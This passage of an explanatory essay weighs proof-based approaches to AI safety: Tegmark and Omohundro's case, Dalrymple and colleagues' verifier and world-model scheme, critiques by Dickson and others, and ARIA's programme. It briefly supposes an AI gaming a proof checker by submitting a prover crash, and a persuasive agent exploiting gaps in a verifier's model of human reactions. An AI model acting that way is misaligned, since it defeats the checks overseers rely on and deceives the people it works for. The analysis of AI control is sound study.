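Tegmark and Omohundro cited two systems as evidence of progress. One from OpenAI proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. Both systems were proving theorems that somebody had already stated. Tether's proofs, which a language model wrote in 2026, are more recent evidence and concern security software. But a policy of 24 rules is much smaller than a kernel, and people still had to decide which properties were worth proving. The seL4 prices come from people who worked with the tools of more than a decade ago, so they may overstate what such a proof would cost today.

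The checker would matter more if AI wrote the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the program that checks the proof, and they note that a checker for Metamath needs only 300 lines of Python. The automatic solvers behind seL4's machine-code proofs and the web-request gate are far larger. One tool in the audit of distributed systems counted a prover crash as a success. A human would probably notice such an error, but an AI system that searches through millions of attempts for one the tool accepts might submit the crash as a proof.

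### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to control AI systems more capable than people. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently capable and hostile system may find a way to do so.

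The argument is correct about a finite mathematical model, but it gives less practical guidance than it seems to. The proof that must exist could be too long for anyone to find or check, since a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,600,000,000 possible states. A property may be true even if nobody has found a proof of it, and a proven property can fail in a real machine that differs from the model. The argument also applies only to properties that someone has stated formally, which leaves out the harm in the message to the accounts department.

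Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that requirements such as not driving humanity extinct are hard to formalise, and recommend starting with ones that are easy to write down, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also expect most deployed systems to be ordinary code with proofs instead of neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn them into this code. Such code would replace the opaque agent in the mail example, but it would still need a definition of a harmful message.

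Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme lets developers keep an opaque neural network, because a verifier can check its outputs against the world model and the specification, much as a reference monitor checks requests. They also allow the rigour of the world model to vary, so a sensor could be modelled exactly and a social process more loosely.

One proposal is to model people by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which one will occur. In the mail example, let B(m) be the set of things the accounts department might do on receiving message m. The verifier approves m only if nothing in B(m) is harmful. This is sound if B(m) always contains what the department really does. But if B(m) contains everything a person could do, the verifier has to reject almost every message, because each might lead to a harmful payment. If B(m) is smaller, somebody has to justify what it leaves out, and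 a persuasive agent may be able to produce exactly those reactions.

Critics have concentrated on this step. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing that the approach is meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could construct a set of behaviours certain to contain the real one, or a specification that rules out such exploitation. Another comment described the claim that one could do this without making the guarantee empty as "risible".

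Some of the same difficulties arise in modeling systems much simpler than human psychology. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions, an error rate of one in a thousand reduces the guarantee to about 37%, while one in a million leaves it at 99.9%. Kernel developers can aim for the lower error rate because engineers design processors to behave predictably.

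Dickson objects that proofs concern systems of symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to show that its software was free of certain errors, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. He also argues that AI is more likely to help with proving theorems than with building the models and specifications, which he regards as the harder part.

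His example of a chatbot reply that someone might post on social media or email to a stranger applies directly to the mail agent. The builder of the world model cannot know in advance whose mind it must describe.

Defenders replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the 2024 paper makes. Martinez Suñe noted that the paper's safety specification may contain probabilities, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Another reader of Dickson's essay objected that he had imagined simulating whole human bodies to decide whether a DNA sequence is safe, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens.

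The defenders are right about the paper, but a probabilistic guarantee does not solve the problem in the mail example. Proving that at most one message in 10,000 leads to a fraudulent payment would require the same model of the people who receive the messages. Without it, the figure would be an estimate from past experience, which may no longer hold when attackers change their methods. The reply about narrower guarantees is more convincing, because a machine can check actions against a list of forbidden sequences, just as the gateway can check addresses against a list.

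The two sides are closer on ordinary software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that he broadly favours using AI to build formally verified tools, but that this does not replace work on AI safety. He added that restricting people to such tools in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dickson also expects verification to keep making code more reliable, including code for power plants and water treatment.

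The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple to direct a programme in this field, has moved in the same direction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". In November 2025 ARIA said it had cancelled the selection of teams for one part of the programme and was expanding another into a general set of tools for mathematical assurance, covering software and hardware verification and auditable multi-agent systems. According to ARIA's programme page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often write a specification about a machine's states without modelling its users.
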